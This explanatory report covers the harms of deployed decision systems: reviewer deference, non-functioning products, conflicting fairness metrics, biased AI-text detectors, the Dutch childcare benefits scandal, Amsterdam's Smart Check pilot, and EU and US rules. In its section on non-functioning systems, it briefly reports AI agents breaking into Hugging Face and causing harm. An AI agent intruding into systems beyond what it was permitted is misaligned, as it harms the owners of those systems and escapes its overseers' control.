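Human reviewers may not correct a system's errors, even though deployers often assume they will. Reviewers may defer to the output, especially if they do not know how the system produced it. Idaho used a formula to set limits on Medicaid assistance for people with developmental and intellectual disabilities. In an account that Raji and colleagues quote, the people reviewing appeals said it was beyond their authority and expertise to question the result.

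In Britain, after the BBC exposed cheating in English tests for international students, the testing company ETS used voice recognition to find people who had sent someone else to take the exam. It classified 58% of 58,459 tests as invalid and another 39% as questionable. The Home Office started cancelling the visas of people with "invalid" tests, although it lacked the expertise to check the results and did not initially seek an expert opinion. Experts' later estimates of the error rate ranged from 1% to 30%. Of 12,500 people who appealed against their immigration decisions, 3,600 won, but some won on grounds other than disproving the accusation. The 29% success rate therefore does not measure how often the software was wrong or how many of its errors a careful official would have caught.

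The benefits office could measure deference directly by taking 40 old letters whose urgency it already knows, attaching the wrong label to each, and mixing them with correctly labelled ones. One group of clerks would judge the letters with labels and another without. If the clerks without labels judged 36 of the 40 mislabelled letters correctly and those with labels only 24, deference would account for 12 errors. The test matters most if the office plans to give the labels more influence, for example by letting clerks close unflagged letters after a quick look.

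### When a system does not work

The calculation of 80 serious harms a year assumes that the classifier is worth having. Raji and colleagues call this the functionality assumption and argue that people make it far too readily about AI. They find it among critics of AI as well as sellers. For example, researchers look for a compromise between accuracy and fairness without first checking that the system is accurate.

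To show how often the assumption fails, they took a database of more than 800 AI incidents and controversies and selected 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which the reported harm came from a failure of the technology. They grouped the failures by their source:

- **Impossible tasks.** No software can infer criminality from a face, because there is no plausible connection between the two. Predictive policing would need accurate data on when and where crimes occur, which does not exist.
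- **Engineering failures.** Idaho's developers had to discard two-thirds of their records because of errors before they derived the assistance formula from the rest.
- **Failures in use.** In one year, Las Vegas police used unsuitable photographs in almost half of their facial recognition searches.
- **Misleading claims.** Amazon said police should set its face recognition service to a confidence threshold of 95% or 99%, but it had promoted the service with thresholds of 80% or 85%.

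Their main conclusion is that a product that does not work should not be on the market, because it has no benefits to weigh against its harms. Making its errors fairer or its output easier to explain would not change that. Other industries already treat faulty products this way. In 2014, for instance, Nest Labs recalled a smoke and carbon monoxide detector because people could silence its alarm by waving and might do so by accident.

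The 283 cases cannot show what share of deployed systems fail, since journalists collect controversies and not routine successes. The paper also called fears of losing control of highly intelligent AI "extremely premature". That judgment looks worse now, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did harm because they were very capable. The paper's argument remains strong for narrow systems that make decisions about people, particularly when the deployer has never tested the supplier's claims.

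Whether a system works is often a matter of degree. Version 1 of the sepsis model missed two-thirds of cases at Michigan, but in the randomised study, patients received antibiotics 42 minutes sooner when a pharmacist also got a notice. A hospital that doesn't notify a pharmacist might get the extra alerts without the faster treatment.

Withdrawal is clearly right when the task is impossible, because retraining cannot help if the inputs have no connection to the outcome being predicted. It is also right when the system does no better than the organisation could realistically do without it. If the benefits office went back to opening letters in order of arrival, all 8,000 urgent letters would be late, and if one in ten of those delays caused serious harm, the number of serious harms would rise from 80 to 800. But the office could also pay clerks to skim every letter on arrival. At a minute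 per letter, skimming 200,000 letters a year would take about 3,300 hours, which is roughly the work of two full-time clerks. If the clerks missed fewer than 10% of the urgent letters, keeping the classifier would save two salaries, but some claimants would lose homes they could have kept.

Operators should stop using some systems before they have finished measuring the harm. If false alarms from an agency's fraud detector can bankrupt people before anyone can correct the mistake, the agency should stop acting on the detector's flags while staff check a sample. The agency may recover some payments late, but it can't easily reverse a bankruptcy.

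Organisations sometimes keep a system despite clear evidence against it. Raji and colleagues cite a New York transport authority that went ahead with facial recognition after a pilot with a reported error rate of 100%. They also describe an Indiana governor who persisted with automated welfare decisions under a $1.4 billion contract while denials rose by 54%. Deployers can withdraw a system more easily if they agree the conditions for doing so before buying it, and Raji and colleagues recommend setting performance requirements at that stage. For the letter classifier, the contract could let the office stop paying if the miss rate rises above that of two clerks skimming the post.

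## Measuring unequal harm between groups

The benefits office's classifier misses 25% of the urgent letters from second-language writers and 8.3% of those from everyone else. Second-language writers send 10% of the letters but suffer 25% of the misses (200 of 800). At a rate of one serious harm per ten misses, they suffer about 20 of the office's 80 serious harms a year.

A manager who looked only at the overall miss rate of 10% would have no reason to suspect this. The overall rate is an average in which the larger group counts for more:

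0.1 × 25% + 0.9 × 8.3% = 10%

If the classifier missed half of the urgent letters from second-language writers, the overall miss rate would rise only to 12.5%.

### Error rates for each group

The office has to count errors separately for each group. Besides the miss rate and precision, it can compare the false-alarm rate, which is the share of non-urgent letters that the classifier flags. Requiring any one of these three rates to be the same in every group is a possible definition of fairness. To fill in the table for the benefits office, suppose that its 4,800 false alarms are spread evenly across non-urgent letters, so that the false-alarm rate is the same in every group.

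| | Second-language writers | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Letters | 20,000 | 180,000 |
| Urgent letters | 800 | 7,200 |
| Misses | 200 | 600 |
| False alarms | 480 | 4,320 |
| Miss rate | 25% | 8.3% |
| False-alarm rate | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Precision | 56% | 60% |

The threefold difference between the groups appears only in the classifier's miss rate. The false-alarm rate is the same for both groups, and precision, the one rate that clerks notice as they work, is nearly the same.

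### Why the measures conflict

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that all three rates generally cannot match between two groups when the condition the system looks for is more common in one group than in the other.

If 4% of a group's 1,000 letters are urgent, a classifier with a miss rate of 10% catches 36 of the 40 urgent letters. At a precision of 60%, those 36 are 60% of its flags, so it flags 60 letters in total and 24 are false alarms. The other 960 letters are ordinary, so the false-alarm rate is 2.5%.

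Now take 1,000 letters from a group in which 8% are urgent, and keep the same miss rate and precision. The classifier catches 72 of the 80 urgent letters, flags 120 letters in all, and raises 48 false alarms among 920 ordinary letters. The false-alarm rate is 5.2%. Chouldechova's identity gives the same results for any values:

false-alarm rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × (1 − miss rate)

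Here p is the share of cases in the group that have the condition. If two groups have the same precision and miss rate but different values of p, their false-alarm rates have to differ, unless the classifier never raises a false alarm. The office could instead hold the false-alarm rate at 2.5% in both groups, but then precision would be 60% in one and 76% in the other.

Chouldechova was writing about COMPAS, software that scores US criminal defendants on how likely they are to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk score. Northpointe, the developer, replied that a high-risk score was equally likely to be right for both groups. Both claims were correct. In the data on 6,150 defendants in Broward County, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two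 years. At those rates, if precision and miss rates were equal for both groups, the false-alarm rate would be about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. The actual gap was larger because COMPAS also missed fewer of the Black defendants who reoffended, and under the identity a lower miss rate means a higher false-alarm rate.

Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved a related result about the scores themselves. If a given score corresponds to the same probability in both groups, the average score among people with the same outcome will generally differ between the groups. Better engineering cannot remove these conflicts, so somebody has to decide which kind of equality to give up.

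This conflict disappears when p is the same for both groups, as it is at the benefits office, where urgent letters make up 4% of the post from each. The theorem therefore doesn't excuse the office's classifier. If the classifier missed 8.3% of the urgent letters from second-language writers, as it does for everyone else, it would catch about 733 of them. With the same 480 false alarms, its precision would also be 60%, so all three rates would match between the groups. A supplier that cites an impossibility theorem in response to a complaint about unequal miss rates should first have to show that the condition occurs more often in one group than in the other.

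### Choosing a measure from the harm

A deployer often cannot equalise every measure, so it should start with the error that hurts people. The benefits office should compare miss rates, and an agency that looks for fraud should compare false-alarm rates. Precision matters most where an official treats the flag as evidence. If high-risk scores are wrong more often for one group, a judge who gives them all the same weight will treat that group more harshly than the evidence justifies.

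Chouldechova makes the link between error rates and harm exact for a simple sentencing rule, in which high-risk defendants get the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. Among people who would not reoffend, the average extra penalty for one group is:

(maximum penalty − minimum penalty) × difference in false-alarm rates

If a high score adds 12 months to a sentence and the false-alarm rates are 40% in one group and 20% in the other (invented figures), harmless people in the first group serve 2.4 months longer on average. If a court used the same score to offer support, the difference could favor the first group, because a high score would bring a benefit. For this reason, Chouldechova treats fairness as a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one. An auditor needs to know what happens to people after they are flagged before choosing a measure.

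Equal miss rates are also not enough, because the office could achieve them by making the classifier worse for everyone except second-language writers. If both groups had a 25% miss rate, the classifier would miss 2,000 urgent letters instead of 800, and second-language writers would be no better off. The office should report each group's rate alongside the gap, and close the gap by reducing the higher rate.

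### Detectors of AI-written text

Schools, universities and journals use detectors to find text that a language model wrote. A flag can lead to an accusation of cheating, so the false-alarm rate matters most to honest writers.

*GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) tested seven popular detectors on human-written essays: 91 for TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers, and 88 by US eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.22% of the TOEFL essays and 5.19% of the American ones as AI-generated. All seven flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays, and at least one flagged 89 of the 91. A teacher who tried detectors until one gave a positive result could therefore have accused almost all the TOEFL writers.

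The TOEFL essays, which came from a Chinese educational forum, probably also differed from the American 13-year-olds' essays in subject, purpose and the age of their writers. To test whether wording caused the gap in false-alarm rates, the researchers had ChatGPT revise the TOEFL essays to make the word choices more like a native speaker's. The average false-alarm rate fell sharply, to 11.77%, even though an AI system had now worked on the essays. When they had ChatGPT simplify the American essays, the rate rose from 5.19% to 56.65%.

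Many detectors rely on perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a language model finds a text. Models tend to write predictable sentences, but so do people with a limited vocabulary. The TOEFL essays that all seven detectors flagged had significantly lower perplexity than the rest. The benefits office could run a similar experiment by having a clerk reword some of the missed letters from second-language writers without changing the facts. If the classifier then flags them, the wording caused the misses.

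Liang and colleagues acknowledged that their samples were small and that most of the detectors used GPT-2, an old model. Turnitin, which sells detection software to universities, later disputed the extent of the problem. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), the company reported a significant difference between native and non-native writers only for texts below its recommended minimum of 300 words. Turnitin was testing its own product, but a university could check the claim on its students' old essays.

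A much larger evaluation suggests that false-alarm rates depend heavily on the choice of detector. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, used 135,389 academic manuscripts by non-native writers, each paired with a professionally edited version. They treated the manuscripts from 2018 to 2022 as human-written because nearly all of them predate ChatGPT. On these manuscripts, the false-alarm rates of 13 detectors ranged from 0.0% to 100.0%.

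| Detector | False alarms, original | False alarms, edited |
|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| RoBERTa | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The same human edits made some detectors more likely to flag a manuscript and others less likely, and heavier editing tended to go with larger shifts. The shifts were big enough to matter in practice for 7 of the 13 detectors. Differences in subject or ability cannot explain the shifts, because each comparison involves one author and one manuscript.

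The study includes no native writers, so it cannot measure a gap between groups. One of its authors also works for Wordvice, the editing company that supplied the manuscripts. A detector that flags everything has the same false-alarm rate for every group, so it would pass a fairness test on that measure despite being useless. Binoculars almost never flagged these writers' work, but a detector can achieve that by rarely flagging anything, and the false-alarm rate does not measure how much AI-written text it catches. Liang and colleagues strongly cautioned against using detectors to assess students. The newer figures support that caution for most of the detectors Park and colleagues tested, but they do not show that every detector is unfair.

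### Cost as a stand-in for illness

In the detector studies, the researchers knew which texts people had written. Fairness is harder to check when the labels are wrong for one group, because error rates measured against those labels can look equal across groups even when the true rates differ.

US health systems use commercial software to choose patients with complex needs for extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used algorithm and compared Black and white patients with the same risk score. The Black patients were considerably sicker, with more signs of uncontrolled illness. The researchers estimated that the bias cut the number of Black patients identified for extra care by more than half, and that removing it would raise the percentage of Black patients receiving additional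 help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The algorithm predicted what a patient's care would cost, and its users treated that as a measure of how ill the patient was. But Black patients had less access to care, so health systems spent less on them than on equally ill white patients. Black patients were therefore sicker, on average, than white patients with the same predicted cost. An auditor who compared predicted with actual costs could have found the algorithm accurate for both groups and passed it. The researchers found the problem by comparing the predictions with measurements of health.

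The remedy was correspondingly simple. Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms* reports that changing what the algorithm predicted, so that it no longer relied on cost alone, reduced the bias by 84%. The change didn't require a new kind of model or treating one group's scores differently.

The benefits office would make the same mistake if it saved clerks' time by labelling an old letter urgent whenever the writer had also telephoned. People who struggle with English may be less willing to phone. Without a phone call, their urgent letters would be labelled ordinary in the training data, and an audit using the same labels would not count any of them as misses.

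### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch tax authorities wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud and demanded repayments that often reached tens of thousands of euros. Some families lost their homes. The cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021. A biased algorithm was only part of what happened, although accounts of the dangers of AI often cite the affair as a case of such an algorithm ruining people.

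Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes the "risk classification model" that the authorities used from 2013 to look for incorrect applications. Its developers compared past applications that officials had judged correct with those judged incorrect, and chose several dozen risk factors, including whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. Each factor added points to an application's score. Low-scoring applications went through automatically, and the highest-scoring ones went to an official, who received no explanation of the score. The family's payments stopped as soon as its application was selected for review.

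The Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) found in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* that the use of nationality in the model was unlawful, because the tax authorities could have managed with less intrusive data, and discriminatory, because they had no objective justification for it. The government told Amnesty that considering citizenship did not make nationality a risk factor. Amnesty was plainly right to answer that scoring people on whether they are Dutch is scoring them on nationality.

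The rest of the harm came from rules and from people:

- The law paid benefits in advance and settled the final amount later, so a family could owe back money it had already spent on childcare.
- A missing signature or a late contribution was enough for officials to reclaim everything the family had received.
- Officials automatically treated parents whom they had labelled as fraudsters as acting deliberately or with gross negligence if they had to repay more than €3,000. Those parents could not pay in instalments.
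- The authorities had to recover enough money to cover the cost of their fraud detection, which rewarded them for making accusations whether or not they were true.
- Officials also searched by nationality themselves, without the model. After an alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they investigated all 6,047 Ghanaian applicants.

Parents who went to court often lost. The country's highest administrative court upheld rulings against them, and the chairman of the data protection authority accused the court of discrimination, according to Dutch News' *Highest Dutch court accused of ‘discrimination’ after childcare benefits scandal* (2021).

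Sources disagree about how much the model contributed to the scandal. Amnesty, a critic of the model, calls it a "small but important" aspect. Dutch News' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024) reports that a parliamentary inquiry found algorithms played a key part. BTW Media, a trade site, stresses that the model's selections were not final decisions, and that a later inquiry found failures by government, parliament and the courts.

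It helps to separate two factors:

harm to a group = people wrongly flagged × harm from each wrong flag

The model and the officials' own searches affected how many people were flagged and which groups they came from, while law and policy mostly determined how much harm a flag did. Without the citizenship factor, the authorities would probably have spread the accusations more evenly, but the €3,000 rule would still have ruined families. With gentler rules, a discriminatory model would still have been wrong, but an honest parent flagged by mistake might have faced a delayed payment and some paperwork instead of losing a home. The cabinet admitted that the tax authorities were more likely to investigate parents with foreign or dual nationality. That is a difference in how often they flagged people, and Amnesty's account doesn't give the model's false-alarm rates by nationality, so nobody can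 work out from it how many of the wrong accusations the citizenship factor caused.

In May 2026 a Dutch state commission urged the government to stop profiling citizens with large-scale data analysis to detect fraud and crime, according to NL Times' *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt* (2026).

### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam's officials knew this history when they began to design Smart Check in 2019. The model was meant to replace the caseworker who decides which welfare applications go to investigators. The city had been finding nothing wrong in more than half of its investigations of applications. It hoped to investigate fewer people and find more errors among those it did investigate.

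Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes how the city developed its model. The developers trained it on 3,400 past investigations. They used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and number of past addresses, and left out gender, nationality and age. They chose a type of model whose predictions people can inspect, and consulted Deloitte and the city's privacy officials. An advisory council of benefits recipients and advocates opposed the project throughout, arguing that the model was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

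The first version of Amsterdam's welfare fraud algorithm was biased even though it had no information about nationality. The journalism organisation Lighthouse Reports obtained the error counts for each group and published them in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

| Measure, first model | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants | Worse for |
|---|---|---|---|
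| Flagged, out of all applicants | 53.0% | 34.6% | Non-Dutch |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 17.7% | 13.7% | Non-Dutch |
| False-alarm rate (wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation) | 43.9% | 25.9% | Non-Dutch |
| Precision | 66.7% | 60.4% | Dutch |

The table implies that investigators thought about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants and 47% of the Dutch applicants in this data deserved investigation. With shares that different, the city could not equalise every measure, which is Chouldechova's conflict in a real system. The city also could not treat the shares as facts about applicants, because they depended on staff judgements that it admitted were subjective.

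Amsterdam chose to equalise the share of each group's applicants who were wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It rejected precision as more about efficiency than the effect on vulnerable groups. The choice was reasonable given the harm, but it made the disparity look smaller. By the city's measure, non-Dutch applicants were 1.3 times as likely as Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged, but the figure rises to 1.7 if we count only applicants who had done nothing to warrant investigation.

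The city then changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to people with non-Western ones. It did the reverse among cases that had not deserved investigation. On the test data, most of the gap by nationality disappeared, and the city's own tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the difference in precision grew, and so did a gap the city had not looked for, between full-time parents and other applicants.

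In 2023 the city tried the new version on nearly 1,600 real applications. (The Dutch government's algorithm register dates the pilot from April to July, while Lighthouse Reports gives June to August.) The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was hardly any better at finding applications that deserved investigation. Its bias had also reversed. Dutch applicants were now more likely than non-Dutch ones to be wrongly flagged, and women were 22% more likely than men.

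Lighthouse Reports thinks the cut-off was too low. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people on benefits. A higher cut-off would have reduced the number of flags, but it is less clear why the bias changed direction. Chance may have contributed, since with 1,600 applications there were few wrongful flags in each group to compare. The rates that had been equal on old applications were no longer equal on new ones.

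The city stopped the pilot in November 2023, after spending about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. Caseworkers took over again, although the city's own tests had found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, objected that returning to the caseworkers was also a decision, because their bias remained. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised the city, thought that no technical correction could justify predicting people's behaviour in this way. Berkers is right that a deployer should compare a model with the process it replaces. But in the pilot, Smart Check was neither less biased nor more accurate than the caseworkers, so even by that standard the city had little reason to keep it.

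### Groups that nobody records

All of these comparisons require knowing which group each person belongs to. The benefits office does not record anyone's first language, so a real office in its position would have the letters, the flags and the misses but could not calculate the 25%.

Leaving group membership out of the data doesn't prevent unequal treatment, as Smart Check's first version showed. Amsterdam could test for it because the city had nationality in its own records, even though the model did not use it. This would have been harder for the Dutch tax authorities. Since 2014 the Dutch population register has listed only Dutch nationality for Dutch citizens, so an auditor with recent data could not tell which of them also held another. The tax authorities still had older records of dual nationality, but the data protection authority held that they should not have been using them. IAPP's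 *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros* reports the resulting fine. An auditor can use such data to find discrimination, but an agency can also use it to discriminate. Whether a deployer may hold it depends on privacy and discrimination law.

Many researchers use a stand-in when they don't know which group each person belongs to. For example, to check whether academics who aren't native speakers write more predictable English, Liang and colleagues compared abstracts from 1,574 conference papers by the country where the authors were based. This counts a Chinese researcher at an American university as a native speaker. Such mistakes usually make a gap between groups look smaller than it is. Suppose the benefits office used a record of who had ever asked for an interpreter, which correctly marked 80% of the second-language writers of urgent letters but also marked 5% of the others.

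| | Urgent letters | Misses | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked as second-language | 1,000 (640 correctly) | 190 | 19% |
| Not marked | 7,000 | 610 | 8.7% |

The gap shrinks from 16.7 percentage points to about 10, though the classifier has not changed. This calculation assumes that the classifier does equally well on writers who are identified in the record and those who are overlooked. If clerks guessed from the writing instead, they would mostly recognise the least fluent writers, whose letters the classifier probably misses most often, and the measured gap could be too large.

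Rather than guess, the office could add a voluntary question about language when it telephones 100 people whose urgent letters it missed and 100 whose urgent letters it opened on time. Suppose 25 people in the first group and 8 in the second say that English is not their first language. Scaled up to 800 missed letters and 7,200 opened on time, second-language writers account for about 200 of the missed letters and 576 of those opened on time, a miss rate of 26%. The rate for everyone else is 8.3%. Samples this small leave a wide margin of error. People who struggle with English may also be less likely to answer the phone, so interpreters should make some of the calls.

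If the office needs figures for every letter, it can keep the group data away from the people who run the classifier. Amsterdam could not legally give Lighthouse Reports its applicants' records, so the journalists designed the tests, the city ran them, and the city shared only the totals for each group. The weakness of this arrangement is that the journalists had to trust the city's numbers, and the city could not reproduce all of its own earlier results. In 2017 the Dutch tax administration told the data protection authority that it had no data on the dual nationality of Dutch applicants and did not select people for checks by nationality. Two years later a senior official conceded that this had been wrong or incomplete. An outside body that holds the data and runs the tests itself would be safer.

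A deployer can still only test the groups it thinks of. Amsterdam did not check parents, and de Zwart warned that a model could treat migrants fairly on average while treating migrant women unfairly. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* notes anecdotal evidence that detectors mistake autistic people's writing for AI, but few universities could check this, because they do not know which students are autistic. The benefits office can look for groups it has overlooked by having clerks read a few dozen missed letters. If many come from carers, or from people who dictated their letters to a neighbour, the office has found another group whose miss rate it should measure.

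## What law and bank supervision require

The benefits office now has more problems than it can fix at once: 800 misses a year, a miss rate three times as high for second-language writers, and possibly high miss rates in other groups it has not checked. It will have to rank them, but the law may require some work however low it ranks. If the law requires technical documentation, the staff must write it even if they believe that telephoning claimants would prevent more evictions. The office should first find out what the law requires, then spend its remaining time and money where they will prevent the most harm.

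The minimum requirements depend on who uses the system and where. The same classifier would come under different rules at a benefits office in the European Union, an American bank and a US federal agency.

### Systemic risk and high risk in the EU

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

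In the EU's AI Act, "systemic risk" means large-scale harm that could spread from the most capable general-purpose models. The act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the figure in California's SB 53. The duties fall on the model's provider. For example, the EU's code of practice calls for each provider to assign responsibility for risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance (European Commission, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, 2026). A benefits office does not take on these duties by paying to use such a model.

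"High risk" describes how a system is used, so the same small model can be high-risk in one job and almost unregulated in another. The European Commission's *AI Act* page ranks high-risk uses below a short list of banned practices, such as social scoring, and above the limited-risk and minimal-risk systems that make up the majority.

Under Article 6 of the act, a system can be high-risk for either of two reasons. The first is that it is a product regulated under product safety law, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an independent assessment before sale. A sepsis model sold in Europe would probably be high-risk for this reason. The second is that its use is listed in Annex III, which covers specific uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice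 and elections. The list is exhaustive, so a use that is not on it is not high-risk under this part of the act, even if it causes serious harm.

The list in Annex III includes several systems from earlier sections, such as credit scoring of individuals and software that flags benefit applications for a fraud investigation, as Amsterdam's Smart Check did. It doesn't include predicting whether molecules are toxic or ranking posts on a social network. The act doesn't cover purely military systems, so it would not apply to one like Lavender. Annex III mostly covers decisions in which an unfair or unreliable system can hurt the person being assessed, so a deployer can infer very little from a system's absence from the list about whether it could contribute to a catastrophe.

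### The Commission's draft guidelines

On 19 May 2026 the European Commission published its interpretation of these rules, the *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The consultation closed in July. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reported on 20 November that the Commission had not yet adopted a final text. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the act. The guidelines are still the best available evidence of how regulators will read it.

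Under the European Commission's draft, a system can be high-risk even if a person makes the final decision, because only its intended purpose determines whether it falls under Annex III. The act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so that oversight cannot also exempt them. Excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough either if the provider's sales material presents the product as suitable for them.

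A system that does fall under Annex III can still escape the high-risk class if it meets one of four conditions in Article 6(3).

| Condition | An example the Commission accepts | The letter classifier |
|---|---|---|
| It performs a narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Arguable |
| It improves the result of finished human work | Pointing out errors in a completed document | No, because clerks have not yet opened the letter |
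| It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them | Checking completed eligibility decisions for inconsistencies | No, because it scores new letters |
| It prepares for an assessment | Giving a case handler the relevant legal provisions | Arguable |

The Commission reads all four exemptions narrowly, because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. An exempt system must not materially influence the outcome of a decision. A provider cannot split a system into harmless-looking parts and claim an exemption for each, because regulators will assess the parts together if their combined output influences decisions about individuals.

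None of the exemptions applies if the system profiles people. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, behaviour or economic situation. Using someone's age to predict whether they will repay a loan is profiling, but just recording it may not be.

### The letter classifier under Article 6

The office has to establish whether Annex III covers the classifier before it considers any exemption. The relevant entry covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The classifier decides which letters clerks open first, and the clerks then handle each claim by the usual rules, so it does none of these things. According to the Commission, the entry does not cover software that only determines who should assess an application. The office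 could argue that the same reasoning applies to software that only determines when a letter is opened.

The Commission's examples of prioritisation weaken that argument. One is software that allocates limited home-care hours among people who are already eligible. The Commission treats it as high-risk because the order affects their access to care. It also treats a system that assesses and ranks applications for income support as high-risk, and mentions the effect on the "timing" of benefits. For a claimant with no money for food, a late payment would be little better than a refusal. But the income-support system also evaluates eligibility, and the home-care system distributes the service itself. The letter classifier does neither, so the question is open.

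(Annex III also covers the sorting of emergency calls and the triage of emergency patients. A letter to a benefits office is urgent in the ordinary sense, but it is not a call for police, firefighters or medical aid.)

If Annex III does cover the classifier, the office's best hope is the exemption for narrow procedural tasks. The act's own examples of such tasks include a system that "classifies incoming documents into categories", which seems to describe the classifier exactly. The flag also has no effect on whether a claimant qualifies for benefits.

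The European Commission, however, does not exempt systems that score, rank or make a value judgement about material relevant to a decision. It would exempt software that an immigration authority uses to file visa documents into fixed folders, as long as the software does not rank them in a way that evaluates them. The letter classifier produces a score, and the office uses it to put some people's letters ahead of others'. The preparatory exemption has a similar problem, because it covers general supporting information and not an evaluation of the individual case. If one miss in ten causes serious harm, the office would also be claiming that a system whose errors lead to 80 serious harms a year has a negligible influence.

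The classifier may be profiling the people who write the letters, and if it is, no exemption is available, however procedural the task. The letters contain personal data, and the classifier processes them automatically. A letter is urgent because its writer is about to lose their home or cannot buy food. Predicting that from the text looks very much like evaluating a person's economic situation, even if the office says it evaluates only letters.

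The office should therefore plan for the classifier to be high-risk, not count on an exemption. If it wants to rely on the argument that Annex III does not cover the classifier, it should ask the regulator. An exemption would be much easier to justify for software that sorted the post into appeals, changes of address and medical certificates, because that would not involve assessing anyone's circumstances. But that software would not find the urgent letters.

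### Duties, dates and data

If the classifier is high-risk, the office's duties depend on whether it is a provider or a deployer. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026), a provider has to assess and reduce the system's risks, write detailed technical documentation, assess the system's conformity or have it assessed, and register the system in an EU database. A deployer has lighter duties, such as telling people about the use of AI and assigning competent staff to oversee it.

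An office that trains its own classifier is both provider and deployer. An office that buys one is normally only the deployer, but it can become a provider without developing anything. Telling a general-purpose chatbot to sort letters by urgency is the quickest way to set up a letter classifier in 2026, but it could also require the most paperwork. If that use is high-risk, the office has given the chatbot a new purpose and takes on the provider's duties for the resulting system.

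To claim an exemption, the provider must write down its reasons before the system goes into use, explain why the system does not profile anyone, and register the system. A regulator can ask for the written reasons at any time and can fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid the rules. A system that Annex III never covered needs no such record, but a cautious office would keep one anyway.

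The main duties for high-risk systems are not yet in force. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties will apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 December 2027, instead of August 2026, and to systems covered by product safety law from 2 August 2028.

Legal 500 explains that a high-risk system already in use on the relevant date comes under the act only if its design later changes significantly. Public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. A benefits office that installs its classifier in early 2027 could therefore have more than three years before the duties apply. The delay is a reason not to rush the documentation, but it does not protect claimants whose letters the classifier misses in the meantime. Other laws, including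 those on data protection and discrimination, already apply.

The Omnibus also makes it easier to find bias against groups that nobody records. European data protection law gives extra protection to sensitive data such as ethnicity, religion and health. The AI Act originally let only providers of high-risk systems use such data to find and correct bias. The Omnibus extends this permission, in exceptional cases, to deployers and to systems that are not high-risk. The use must be strictly necessary and subject to safeguards. First language is not on the list of sensitive data, though it can reveal a person's ethnic origin. If a voluntary question about language is enough to measure the gap in miss rates, the office would struggle to show that it also needs to record every claimant's ethnicity.

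### What US bank supervisors ask for

American bank supervisors start from the bank's interests instead of a list of uses. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced guidance dating from 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), also called SR 26-2, covers statistical models and AI that is neither generative nor agentic, which includes most narrow systems. It is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

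SR 26-2 is more a description of good practice than a legal minimum for banks. The agencies do not enforce the guidance itself, and say that a bank will not face supervisory criticism merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of a model leads to a violation of law or to unsafe or unsound practices.

A model's materiality depends on its exposure and its purpose. Exposure is how much the bank's business depends on the model's output. A bank can often measure this, for example by the size of the loan portfolio. Purpose is what the bank uses the model for, and models that help it meet regulatory requirements or manage its financial risks generally count as riskier. The bank then considers materiality alongside the model's inherent risk, which rises with complexity, poor data and the number of assumptions.

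Suppose a bank uses one model to approve loans and another, much like the benefits office's, to find urgent letters from borrowers in financial difficulty.

| | Loan approval model | Letter sorter |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Large, because it shapes the loan portfolio | Small |
| Purpose | Managing the bank's credit risk | Customer service |
| Materiality | High | Probably immaterial |
| What the guidance suggests | Rigorous validation and oversight | Identifying the model, monitoring its performance and watching for changes that would make it material |
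| What an error can do to a customer | Deny them a loan | Delay a reply until they lose their home |

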